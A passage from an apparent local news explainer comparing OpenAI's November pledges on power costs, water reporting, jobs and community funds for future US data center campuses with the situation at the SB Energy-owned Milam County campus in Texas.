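OpenAI's new promises go well beyond what residents heard at the Milam County open house. The company said it would pay the full cost of its electricity and related infrastructure, and provide financial assurances to protect other customers if a project was late or canceled. It also promised to write a "local compact" for each campus with residents' help, publish noise studies and yearly water and electricity figures, and avoid nondisclosure agreements with officials except to protect security and trade secrets.

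However, they apply only to future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). They do not cover the Milam County campus, which was already under construction and which SB Energy owns and will operate. They also do not cover the Oracle sites or Pike County. Of the campuses in the table above, only the one in Georgia looks likely to qualify.

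| | Milam County | Pike County | Future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | SB Energy plans new plants and storage for most of the power | SB Energy pays for all grid upgrades and new lines | OpenAI pays the full cost and gives financial assurances |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling, with no published figure for use | Closed-loop cooling, with yearly reports | A preference for low-water cooling, with published consumption |
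| Jobs | "Thousands" in construction | 35,000 in construction, 2,500 long-term | Published forecasts and yearly hiring reports |
| Community money | No known fund | $40 million each from OpenAI and SB Energy | Investment in priorities chosen with residents |

OpenAI can offer more at a campus it does not own, as it has in Pike County. The $80 million in community funds there comes to $10,000 per megawatt of IT capacity, a rate that would give Milam County about $7.5 million. In Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI is spending $4.8 million on free school meals for all 14,000 students, EconoTimes reported.

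Timing probably explains much of the difference. SB Energy was building in Milam County before data centers became a major election issue, and the county had few legal ways to make demands. The later hosts dealt with a company that badly needed public support.

OpenAI's older pledge, from January 2026, covers every Stargate site, including Milam County. In it, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy and to produce a plan for each community based on local concerns. No plan for Milam County is known.

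OpenAI also agreed in August to follow Governor Abbott's standards for data centers in Texas, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026). These standards matter more to Burlington than the November promises because they do not depend on who owns the campus. They require data centers to pay for their own electric infrastructure and stop relying on taxpayer-funded incentives. A property tax abatement in Milam County would be hard to reconcile with the second requirement. But Abbott leaves office in January, and the standards may be changed or dropped after that.

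In its November announcement, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to limit nondisclosure agreements and require public reports on water, energy, noise and hiring, regardless of who builds a campus. These rules may be the best prospect for Milam County residents. If the Texas legislature adopted them in 2027 and applied them to existing sites, SB Energy would have to publish the figures that residents have been missing since the open house.
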